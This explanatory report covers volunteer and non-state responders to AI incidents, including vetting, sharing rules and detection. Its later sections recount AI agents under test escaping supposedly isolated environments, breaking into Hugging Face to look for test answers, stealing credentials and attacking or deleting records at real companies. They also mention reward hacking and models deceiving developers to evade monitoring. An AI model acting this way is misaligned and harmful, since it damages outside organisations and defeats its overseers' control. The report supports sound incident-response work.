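# Volunteer and non-state responders to AI incidents: the cybersecurity record and its lessons

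## Who responds to an incident, and what counts as an AI incident

Incident response is the work that begins when a computer system fails or comes under attack. Someone has to notice the problem, stop the damage, repair the system and find out what went wrong. The system's owner does part of this. Researchers, network operators, security companies and sometimes strangers do much of the rest, and have done so since the first computer worms spread faster than any single authority could follow. These outsiders often notice the problem before the owner does, but they can usually do little except tell someone, because other people control the records, the accounts and the off switch.

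*M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%, as ransomware gangs tend to do. A year earlier, victims and outside parties each accounted for 43%. These were targeted attacks serious enough for somebody to call in Mandiant, so the shares may not hold for incidents in general.

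A comparable count for AI services is hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the closest figure, a 2025 finding by Yan and colleagues that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Some of those people presumably worked for the provider.

### The responders

Vendors make or sell the system that failed, and normally only they can fix it for everyone. With AI, this role is often split between the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, which chose it and put it to use. The two may know quite different things about a failure.

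Response teams are permanent groups that receive incident reports and coordinate the response, either for a whole country or within one organisation. They are called CERTs (computer emergency response teams) or CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams).

Sector information-sharing centres, or ISACs, pass warnings among organisations in the same sector, so that when one bank is attacked, the others are alerted. The Multi-State ISAC does this for American state and local governments. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with that centre and OpenAI to test AI in those governments' defences. The US government's AI Action Plan also called for an ISAC devoted to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in February 2026 officials were still working out how it should deal with industry. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, plans a similar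 Shared AI Findings Exchange for threats that involve AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026).

Trust groups are closed circles of responders. They admit newcomers whom existing members vouch for, and they share information under agreed limits. Open volunteer coalitions recruit in public, often for a single emergency, and accept people nobody in the group has met.

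Independent evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, test other organisations' AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. When a model misbehaves, these evaluators may be the only outsiders who have examined it closely.

Incident databases collect public accounts of what went wrong. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), modelled partly on CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known software vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker can use). People submit reports to the AIID, and human editors review them. It held a little over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and its record numbers have since passed 1,500. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor that draws on the news instead. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keep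 ten to thirty of them, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Responders can use these databases to check whether the same thing has happened before, though the databases cannot stop an incident themselves.

Not all of these people are volunteers, and most so-called volunteer coalitions include both paid and unpaid responders. A volunteer in the strict sense is not paid for the response, though she may have a full-time job in computer security. An engineer whose employer lends her to the same group for two weeks is a paid non-state responder, and so is an analyst whose company joins because it sells protection against the threat. In the coalition against the Conficker worm, Microsoft employees worked with unpaid researchers. Paid responders answer to their employers, who can recall them or have a lawyer review what they want to publish.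 A volunteer can decide for herself what to publish and can stop at any time.

The AIID has a similar mixture. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that anyone could submit an incident, without reward, but that four named people had filed about half of the 657 incidents on record in May 2024. The most prolific, Daniel Atherton, is one of the database's editors. Another filed under the name of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quite possibly as part of a job.

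### The order of the work

Practitioners divide a response into steps. The names vary between handbooks, but the work comes down to six:

1. Detect: somebody notices a sign that something is wrong, such as odd traffic, a strange bill or a customer's complaint.
2. Check: responders establish whether the sign is real and how urgent it is. Sorting many reports in this way is triage.
3. Report: they tell whoever can act, usually the vendor or developer, and sometimes an authority.
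4. Contain: someone stops the incident from spreading or continuing, without yet repairing what it damaged.
5. Repair: the owners restore the affected systems and remove the cause, which responders call remediation.
6. Investigate: someone works out why it happened and what would prevent a repeat.

The sections below follow this order, after one on recruiting responders. In practice, containment often starts before the checking is finished, and a hasty repair can destroy evidence that an investigator will want later.

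Even the bodies that write the guidance have not settled whether the usual response cycle suits AI. At a workshop in May 2026, two officials of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented the institute's existing response cycle for cybersecurity and asked whether the guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were different (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). They proposed updating the cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI systems and writing separate recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction.

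### What counts as an AI incident

Two definitions are in wide use, and they part ways over events in which nobody came to harm.

The AIID has the broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the database records what public sources report without determining whether the reports are correct. An AI system does not count as "implicated" if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, and such events are excluded. For example, an exposure of employee data through ordinary access controls does not qualify just because the company had gathered the data for an AI programme.

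An event counts as near harm only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Under this rule, the editors don't have to log every time a safeguard works, but they also leave out events that a safety engineer might want to study. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

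The OECD's definition requires actual harm. In the wording of Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
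- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss and damage to a company's reputation counted under property.

The paper defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, and it explicitly includes near misses. The OECD's wording covers development as well as use, so training a model on proprietary material can count as an incident before anyone has used the model.

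An attempted fraud at Ferrari shows the gap. In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker received WhatsApp messages and then a phone call in a cloned voice, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret and urgent deal. Fortune (2024) reported that the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the call ended. No one has reported that Ferrari lost money. The case still qualifies for the AI Incident Database, which lists it as *Incident 966*, because the AI system had done its part of the fraud before the executive stopped the rest. Under the OECD's written definition it is a hazard, because none of the four harms followed.

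The OECD's monitor still classifies the thwarted deepfake scam at Ferrari as an incident. The automatically generated explanation in OECD's *Ferrari Executive Thwarts Deepfake Scam Attempt* (2024) relies on "attempted harm", which is not in the definition. The monitor also gave the incident label to a humanoid robot that hugged a student at a sports event in Xi'an after signal interference, although OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) records no injuries. The loose labelling probably comes from the language models that assign the labels, not from a change of policy. Even so, the monitor's incident counts include some near misses.

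In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure or misuse causes harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is a repeatable weakness in an AI system's behaviour or safeguards, whether or not it has caused harm yet. The distinction between an incident and a near miss is of little help during a response, because nobody knows in the first hours whether there has been harm. It matters afterwards for statistics and for the laws that require companies to report. Those laws set their own, narrower thresholds.

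### Malfunction, misuse and models that exceed their instructions

The clearest kind of AI incident is a malfunction, where a system does its job badly and someone is harmed as a result. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves near children in Xinjiang, reportedly without clear barriers, struck a boy in the abdomen. It is also a malfunction when an AI system invents a legal precedent that a lawyer then files in court.

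Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The system may work exactly as its maker intended. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million financial scam and the planning of attacks with explosives. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1246*, criminals reportedly imitated the chief executive and finance chief of DNB Bank in a live video meeting and asked staff in Singapore to transfer millions. The bank recognised the fraud and avoided any loss.

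Some misuse is directed at the AI system itself. An attacker may talk a customer-support chatbot into handing over control of somebody's account, or steal a model. Raunak and Cihon classify such attacks as incidents with AI as the object, and group misuse and malfunction together as incidents with AI as the subject. Atherton and McGregor also treat security as a separate lens, but allow one event to fall under several lenses. In all these attacks, the responder has a hostile person to find and shut out.

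That feature is missing when a model acts beyond its instructions. The system is competent, often alarmingly so, and pursues a task by means nobody authorised. The main examples are the break-ins of summer 2026, in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

Most official schemes have no separate category for this. Raunak and Cihon list reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut its designers did not intend, under malfunction, alongside invented facts. That grouping is defensible, because the developer is responsible either way and a category based on what a model was "trying" to do invites disputes that logs cannot settle. But whoever has to contain the incident needs to know whether they face a fault or a capable agent with an unfinished task, because the agent, unlike a faulty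 robot, may look for another way round when somebody blocks its path. California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) partly makes this distinction. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell these kinds of incident apart. A company that finds an intruder in its network sees connections, commands and stolen passwords. Its records may look much the same whether a criminal is directing an AI agent or the agent has left a test environment that its developer believes is isolated. The developer holds most of the evidence that would show which happened.

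### Who holds the means of response

Responders rely mostly on five things: a system's logs (the records of what it did), its code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the accounts through which people use it, the machines that host it, and the power to switch it off. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, whereas anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back.

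Logs are the most scattered of the five. Developers and deployers hold the operational data of AI systems, but Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident also appear at cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on a model, and that no single party sees all of them. Logs also expire. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard retention period, but intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, stayed in victims' systems for 393 days on average.

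The table gives the usual holders. Contracts and court orders can change them in a particular case.

| Means | Malware outbreak | AI incident, closed model | AI incident, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Each victim and network operator, for its own systems | Developer, for prompts, outputs and agents' actions; deployer, for its own service; victim, for its own systems | Whoever runs the copy; victim, for its own systems |
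| Code or weights | Anyone with an infected machine has a copy of the malware; the vendor has the source code of the software it exploits | Developer | Anyone who downloads them |
| Accounts | Hosting companies and domain registrars, for services the attacker rents | Developer, or a cloud company that resells access | Nobody needs an account to run the model; a hosting company may have one for the customer |
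| Hosting | Hosting companies, and the owners of infected machines | Developer and its cloud providers | Whoever owns or rents out the hardware |
| Power to switch off | Owner of each infected machine; registrars can cut off domains that the malware uses for commands | Developer, for all users; deployer, for its own service | Whoever runs each copy, or owns the hardware under it |

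## Recruiting responders and deciding whom to trust

Organisers have to decide early whether to let anyone join or only people whom existing members know. An open group can grow to thousands of people in a few weeks, and some of them will have seen things nobody else has. But victims and companies are reluctant to tell such a group anything sensitive, because a competitor, a journalist or the attacker may be reading. They share more with a closed group, though it grows more slowly and tends to fill with people who have similar jobs and already know each other.

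Two large volunteer groups took opposite approaches to admitting members in March 2020, when criminals were using the pandemic as bait for fraud and hospitals feared ransomware. The COVID-19 CTI (cyber threat intelligence) League checked its applicants, while the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, founded five days later, let anyone join.

### How vouching works

In a trust group, a member who vouches for a newcomer stakes some of her own reputation on him. Rules vary, but admission usually goes something like this:

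1. A member proposes a candidate and tells the others who he is, where he works and how she knows him.
2. Other members who have worked with him add their support. Groups often want at least two people to vouch, and any member can object.
3. An administrator confirms that the account asking for access really belongs to the candidate, for example by writing to his work address.
4. The candidate agrees to the group's rules on sharing, and the administrator lets him in, sometimes only to the less sensitive channels at first.
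5. If he breaks the rules, the administrators expel him. In stricter groups the people who vouched for him have to explain themselves as well.

Expulsion is the main penalty, but its effect is limited. An expelled member stops receiving warnings, which hurts if their job depends on them, but keeps the information they have already read.

Members also need to know whom they are talking to. The CTI League made everyone display an employer or organisation beside their name. It later told critics that this was standard practice in trust groups, whose members speak for themselves and not for their employers.

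### The Traffic Light Protocol

Many groups use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* to label what members may pass on. The protocol comes from FIRST, an international association of response teams, and has four labels, one with a stricter variant.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it, such as the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
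| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose a hospital's security officer finds that intruders got in with a stolen password, and wants other hospitals to block the address they connected from. She chooses TLP:AMBER because others need to act on the warning, but making it public would be embarrassing. She puts the label in the subject line and directly before the information, and adds any further limit she wants, such as "do not name the hospital". A member who works at a security company may tell colleagues who need to know and clients who need to protect themselves. If he also wants to tell the company that hosts the attackers' server, which is not a client, he has to ask her first.

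"Clients" here means only people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. A bank that receives a TLP:AMBER warning about a model it uses therefore cannot forward it to the model's developer, which is its supplier, without permission. The source should decide from the start whether to name the developer as a permitted recipient. A responder who pastes the warning into a chatbot to summarise it also sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. FIRST leaves automated exchanges to the people who design them, so a group should make its own rule about using chatbots this way.

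The labels depend on people agreeing to follow them and are not technically enforced. FIRST also states that they are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public agency in the group may have to release a message that its author considered confidential.

### The League and the Coalition

Ohad Zaidenberg, Marc Rogers, Nate Warfield and Chris Mills, who all worked in the technology industry, started the CTI League on 14 March 2020. They did not expect it to grow beyond their circle of friends, according to The Washington Times (2020). Later that month, Reuters reported that the league had nearly 400 members (Menn, 2020). By mid-April it had more than 1,400, in 76 countries.

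The CTI League (2020) stated in its first report that its managers vetted every member. Cybil Portal's *CTI League* describes a restricted-invitation group that reviewed applications submitted through a form. But more than 1,000 people joined within 20 days, or about 50 a day, which left little time to ask others about each applicant. For many members, a manager probably confirmed a name and a job without a colleague vouching for them.

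Still, the League attracted people who could act on the information they received. About 10% of members came from government, 6% from national response teams and 7% from health organisations. Rogers and his colleagues needed such partners because hospitals had no reason to believe a stranger who phoned to say that a foreign state was attacking them.

The CTI League's best-known figures are its own counts of activity, which are easy to misread. Its report states that volunteers *requested* the takedown of 2,833 items in a month, nearly all of them malicious domains, but a summary on its website says the League "helped lawfully take down" the same number. Neither gives the number of sites that went offline because of the League, or how many people those sites would otherwise have deceived.

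The League also reported more than 2,000 vulnerabilities in hospitals, other healthcare facilities and their suppliers, in over 80 countries. Judging by its examples, most involved servers running software with known flaws, such as 22 Pulse VPN and 21 Citrix servers in the first week. Automated scans evidently found most of the vulnerabilities, since volunteers wrote only a little over 10% of the messages in the relevant channel. Telling a hospital about an unpatched server can prevent a disaster, but the League did not report how many hospitals patched theirs.

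For urgent work, the CTI League used a much smaller set of members. In October 2020, a criminal group locked computers at as many as 30 healthcare providers. The League formed a task force of 28 of its more than 1,500 members to trace the attackers' servers, help victims and alert the likely next targets.

Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at the company Sophos, founded the Cyber Threat Coalition on 19 March as an open workspace on Slack, a chat service. It had 1,500 members after a week and over 4,000 after three months. The organisers asked members to add their employer and job title to their screen names, but did not check them. A volunteer from the security company DomainTools recalled that the Coalition was a little chaotic until its leaders reorganised it during the first week. Its main product was a free list of malicious domains for anyone to block.

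The Coalition was slightly less open than its reputation suggested. A steering committee ran it, and more than 100 volunteers had their identities checked through their social media profiles before entering private channels for more sensitive data. Anyone could join the open part, where members were supposed to treat what they read as TLP:GREEN, so the Coalition had to rely on the discretion of people it had not vetted.

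### What the open group's data was worth

The best evidence on either group comes from *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022). Its team joined the Coalition openly as researchers and tracked its list of domains from 31 March to 1 July 2020. They downloaded the list daily at first and every five minutes from mid-April, collecting 46,832 domain names. They wanted to know whether pooling data had found threats that existing defences missed, and whether publishing the list for free had helped defenders.

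Of the 738 people the Coalition had accepted into its group for submitting data, only 47 submitted anything, and ten of them made 90% of the contributions. Just 5.14% of the domains members submitted reached the published list, and nearly everything on that list came from security companies.

The way the organisers checked submissions explains much of this. Volunteers first checked them by hand, which did not scale. The organisers then turned to VirusTotal, which runs suspicious addresses through dozens of security vendors' scanners. Any domain that ten or more scanners flagged went straight onto the list. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that volunteers checked domains with five to nine detections by hand, but Bouwman and colleagues doubt that the small pool of checkers could keep up.

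Requiring ten detections was strict. Only 23 of VirusTotal's 84 domain scanners detected more than 5% of the listed domains, so nearly half of the scanners that contributed much had to detect a domain before it could be published. This kept false alarms rare, but a volunteer who spotted a new scam before the industry did could not get it published, even though the Coalition had been founded to collect such early reports.

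The list also became less focused on the pandemic. Before the organisers reset it for automated checking on 12 April, the list was much shorter and up to 73% of it related to COVID-19. Over the whole period, 2.6% of domains contained a pandemic-related keyword, fewer than the 2.8% that contained "whatsapp". The researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their being listed and found five cases of COVID-19 abuse, 21 of other abuse and three legitimate sites. Most of the rest, 71% of the sample, were unavailable.

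To see what the Coalition had missed, the researchers searched a large record of internet lookups for domains with pandemic keywords. They found 610 that met the ten-scanner rule, and the Coalition had listed 535 of them. Another 5,767 had between four and ten detections. Some of those were surely harmless, but a volunteer group might have added the real threats among them to the list.

To find out whether the list helped defenders, Bouwman and colleagues compared when each domain appeared on it with when registries, registrars and Google Safe Browsing acted against the domain. Registries and registrars can suspend a domain for everyone, and Google Safe Browsing supplies the warnings in major browsers.

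| | All listed domains | Domains with a COVID-19 keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Others acted before the Coalition listed it | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Google Safe Browsing flagged it at some point | 60.6% | 24.6% |
| Registry or registrar suspended it (share of registered domains with usable records) | 30.8% | 22.5% |

On its original subject, the Coalition was ahead of these defences, or was the only one to flag the domain, about three-quarters of the time (some 920 domains). The table slightly overstates the benefit, because customers of the scanners that had flagged a domain were often already protected. When Google flagged a listed domain, it was first in 96.3% of cases.

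Defenders did use the free data. By May, the Coalition had counted more than 60,000 internet addresses that had fetched the list, though this again measures activity. Better evidence comes from Quad9, a free service that looks up web addresses and refuses to connect users to malicious ones. Before 6 May, the share of the list that Quad9 blocked had fallen as low as 30%. After taking in the Coalition's data, it blocked almost the whole list. This gave its users new protection, though nobody knows how many of them would have clicked on the malicious links.

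Bouwman and colleagues conclude that a bigger community does not automatically pool more information, and that an open community needs a way to check contributions that can keep up with its growth. They also suspect that the group's size discouraged some contributors, since any of 4,000 strangers might use their data commercially. In June the organisers introduced a tool that let ordinary members help check contributions, but most had already stopped taking part. Saxe said afterwards that the group had plenty of energy but lacked "the right organizational machinery to funnel that energy".

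The study did not cover private conversations, in which members may have arranged takedowns that left no trace on the list. No equivalent measurements exist for the League, so the record doesn't show which group did more good. Both ended up doing their sensitive work in a small inner circle, which suggests that a new group could combine the two approaches from the start by accepting reports from anyone and having a vetted core handle victims' data. It would need people in place to check incoming reports before it starts publicity.

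### When the mission widens

On 8 April 2020, less than four weeks after its founding, the League set up a team to work on disinformation. Its first report gives four examples of campaigns the team investigated. One linked the virus to 5G equipment, and the other three concerned protest in the United States: slogans urging people not to stay at home, a rally for speech and gun rights at the Alamo in Texas, and "Operation Gridlock", a plan to block streets with cars.

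A website that imitates the World Health Organization to steal passwords is plainly criminal, and a hosting company can check the claim in minutes. But whether a rally endangers hospitals is largely a political question, and security expertise gives nobody special authority to answer it.

The consequences came in November 2023, when the journalist Shellenberger (2023), in *The Censorship-Industrial Complex, Part 2*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the League had been part of a government-backed censorship effort. Citing documents from a leaker inside the group, he testified that volunteers had kept a spreadsheet of details from the Twitter profiles of people who posted an anti-lockdown hashtag, and had discussed takedown requests, fake accounts and ways to get into private groups. The leaker estimated that 12 to 20 active members worked at the FBI or at CISA, the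 US cybersecurity agency. CISA's director had publicly announced a partnership with the League.

The CTI League denied any censorship and said it had created the team only because hospitals asked for help with a flood of misinformation and fraud. About 150 of the team's 400 members were active, compared with over 900 active members in the team that looked for vulnerable medical systems. Volunteers couldn't remove anything themselves and could at most fill in a platform's abuse form. Government agencies joined a couple of weeks after the founding, and Rogers writes in *Statement by Marc Rogers on the CTI League* that they "were guests in our collective". The League removed the names from the files it published because people named in the coverage had received death threats.

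The accusers were not satisfied. In *Censorship Leaders Accuse Us Of Antisemitism And Play The Victim*, Gutentag, Shellenberger and Taibbi (2023) wrote that they had found no evidence of the hospitals' request and that the team had moved on from COVID-19 to political extremism.

The accusers have the stronger case on scope. The League's claim that it defended "healthcare alone" is hard to reconcile with the rallies in its own report. The much larger claim, that governments shaped and used the League to censor Americans, has weaker support. It relies on members' employers and past careers and on anonymous accounts, and an official's participation in a chat channel doesn't prove that his agency directs it. The League's point about abuse forms is correct but leaves out its good contacts at internet companies, which it used against phishing sites. Companies presumably give more weight to a request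 from such a group than to one from an ordinary user.

Although other claims remain in dispute, a side project with about 150 active members came to dominate the public account of the whole League. Vetting did not prevent this. A second member leaked Slack messages soon after the first, according to Public's *Pentagon Was Involved In Domestic Censorship Scheme, New CTIL Whistleblower Files Show*. Managers can check an applicant's identity and skills, but not whether he will still support the group once it takes on different work.

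The precautions take little effort. Before recruiting, founders can write down what the group will and will not handle, and they can let members vote on any change. If hospitals ask for help with rumours, a separate organisation with its own name and members can do that work. An AI response group would face the problem sooner than the League did, because a faked video of a politician may be both an AI incident and political speech.

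### Recruiting for AI incidents

What follows is inference from the cybersecurity record, since the groups of 2020 were fighting criminals and not investigating AI systems.

More than half of the League's members worked in threat intelligence, technology or IT. A group like that could deal with a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into networks, but it would be much less useful when a chatbot gives patients the wrong dose, because the first person needed then is a pharmacist. An AI response group needs people who have tested models and can reproduce a failure that may appear in only one attempt out of fifty. It also needs engineers who understand how a deployer connects a model to instructions, tools and data, because the fault often lies in those connections rather than in the model. And since the evidence will include users' private conversations, the group needs someone competent to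 decide who may read them.

Many of the people with these skills work for the few companies whose models are likely to be involved. If OpenAI's model breaks into a company, as happened in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI employee may be the only member who can interpret what it did. She may also own shares in OpenAI and have a lawyer who wants to see the victim's report. An employee of a rival laboratory has the opposite interest and might be too eager to publish. The League's rule that members display their employer helps, but a group also needs to know about shareholdings, consultancy work and recent jobs.

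The sharing rules need adjusting too. Under plain TLP:AMBER, a laboratory employee may pass a victim's information to any colleague who needs to know, possibly including the lawyers preparing to defend the company against the victim. The source can prevent this by using TLP:RED or by adding a restriction that keeps the information among the named responders. A sensible arrangement would let the developer's staff answer technical questions, but exclude both them and rival laboratories' staff from decisions about what the group concludes and publishes.

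Vouching has become harder to rely on. The Coalition confirmed identities through social media profiles, which anyone can now generate along with a plausible history of posts. A video call is not much better, as the faked meeting at DNB Bank showed. When members vouch properly, they draw on shared experience that an impostor would find hard to learn, as the Ferrari executive did with his question about the book.

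Vouching fails when people vouch for someone they know only online. One person could invent several researchers, do some useful work under each name, and have them vouch for one another. A group can make this harder by requiring two vouchers from different employers, at least one of whom has met the candidate in person. Because an attacker who has taken over a real member's account does not need anyone to vouch for him, the group should also call a member on a number it already has when that member asks for unusually sensitive data or writes from a new account.

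These checks take time, and they favour people who go to the same conferences. A good researcher in Lagos or Dhaka may know no one in the group. She can still send in reports through the open reporting channel, and she can join the core group once members have worked with her and can vouch for her.

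## Noticing an AI failure from outside the company

Outsiders sometimes discover a serious problem while working on something else. The best-known recent example in cybersecurity did not involve AI, and the man who found the problem had advantages that someone watching an AI company from outside usually lacks.

### The XZ backdoor

In early 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running routine speed tests. According to TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor*, he noticed that failed logins through SSH, the usual way to access a Linux machine remotely, were using a surprising amount of processor time. On his machine a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory.

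Freund traced both problems to XZ Utils, a compression package found on many Linux systems. On 29 March he told a public mailing list that somebody had planted a backdoor in the package, giving hidden access to machines that accept SSH logins. He suspected the developer who had added the malicious files, so he warned the Linux distributors instead of reporting the backdoor to the project (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

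He said he was not a security researcher, but everything he needed was on his own computer. He could time logins with the backdoor active and inactive, and record which instructions the processor executed to see where the two runs diverged. He could also compare the project's released packages with its public source code, and he found that the line that triggered the backdoor's installation was only in the packages. Others then used the same material. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script that administrators can use to check whether their system is likely to be vulnerable.

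A customer of a closed AI model can do very little to investigate a failure. She may notice that the answers have become slower or stranger, but she can't inspect the model, and the cause may just be a busy data centre. An open-weight model is easier to investigate because anyone can rerun a failure on the same weights. But the weights are billions of numbers, with no suspicious line of code to find.

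Freund was also lucky. The backdoor was slow because it searched through a program's tables in memory, and he might never have looked if the attackers had made that step faster. They had already changed the next release to remove the memory errors. The malicious files had been public for weeks, and nobody else had raised the alarm. Freund was still in time to prevent most of the damage, because the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux. But his discovery is little help in estimating how many backdoors people miss, because nobody can count the ones still hidden.

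Fast detection can still come too late for many users. In March 2026 Callum McMahon reported malware in a new version of LiteLLM, a package that developers use to connect their software to AI models. He used Anthropic's Claude to help confirm it, according to *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026). PyPI, the public registry from which developers install most Python software, received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package a little over an hour later (PyPI, 2026). Developers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and 40–50% of those installs fetch the newest version. At those rates, more than 100,000 installs would have fetched the malware before the quarantine.

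### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed a break-in to its own systems in July 2026. It uses language models to sort signals from its security systems, and several related signals revealed the intrusion. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack. It had reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents, but thought it might be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

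Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment, which was supposed to be isolated, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

The dates below come from the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
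|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents use other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on the site |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server. They take it offline, and tests resume on 7 July | |
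| 8–9 July | Models under test reach the public internet | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break into production servers and gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines |
| Week of 13 July | | Staff detect the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the attack, source unknown |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
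| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | |
| 20 July | Staff find stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact the company | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | The company says publicly that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI's first statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own infrastructure, and said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own servers, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. The actions that triggered it weren't part of the attack on Hugging Face. A reader of the first statement could easily think that OpenAI had spotted that attack.

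OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk the company gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference. When OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, they learned that it had already done so because an intruder had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and an account on another company's service that OpenAI had just identified as the agents' storage space.

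Hugging Face's own evidence included a server name that pointed to the source, but neither company has said when Hugging Face found the name or how it first interpreted it. The name alone would not have confirmed the source, because OpenAI could have been another victim of the same attacker. The companies needed both sets of records to establish that they were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face did well to catch an unfamiliar kind of attack within days and without a tip from outside. But the agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first foothold to controlling several groups of machines. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company later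 counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from 9 July. This period is two days longer than the one OpenAI gives for the break-in itself, probably because it includes the agents' preparations.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. An OpenAI team saw the message board in late May, but according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 27 June the monitoring worked and the on-call staff found the right test, but they decided to let it continue. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these early signs could have led to a faster response. An outsider who reported odd traffic from OpenAI in June might therefore have reached someone who already had an innocent explanation for it.

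### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. On 23 July, staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They found the first signs that day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, and on 27 July they notified the affected organisations. The public learned of the incidents on 30 July from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

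All three occurred in hacking exercises built by an outside contractor, Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records.
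- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. A security company's scanner installed it and leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third.

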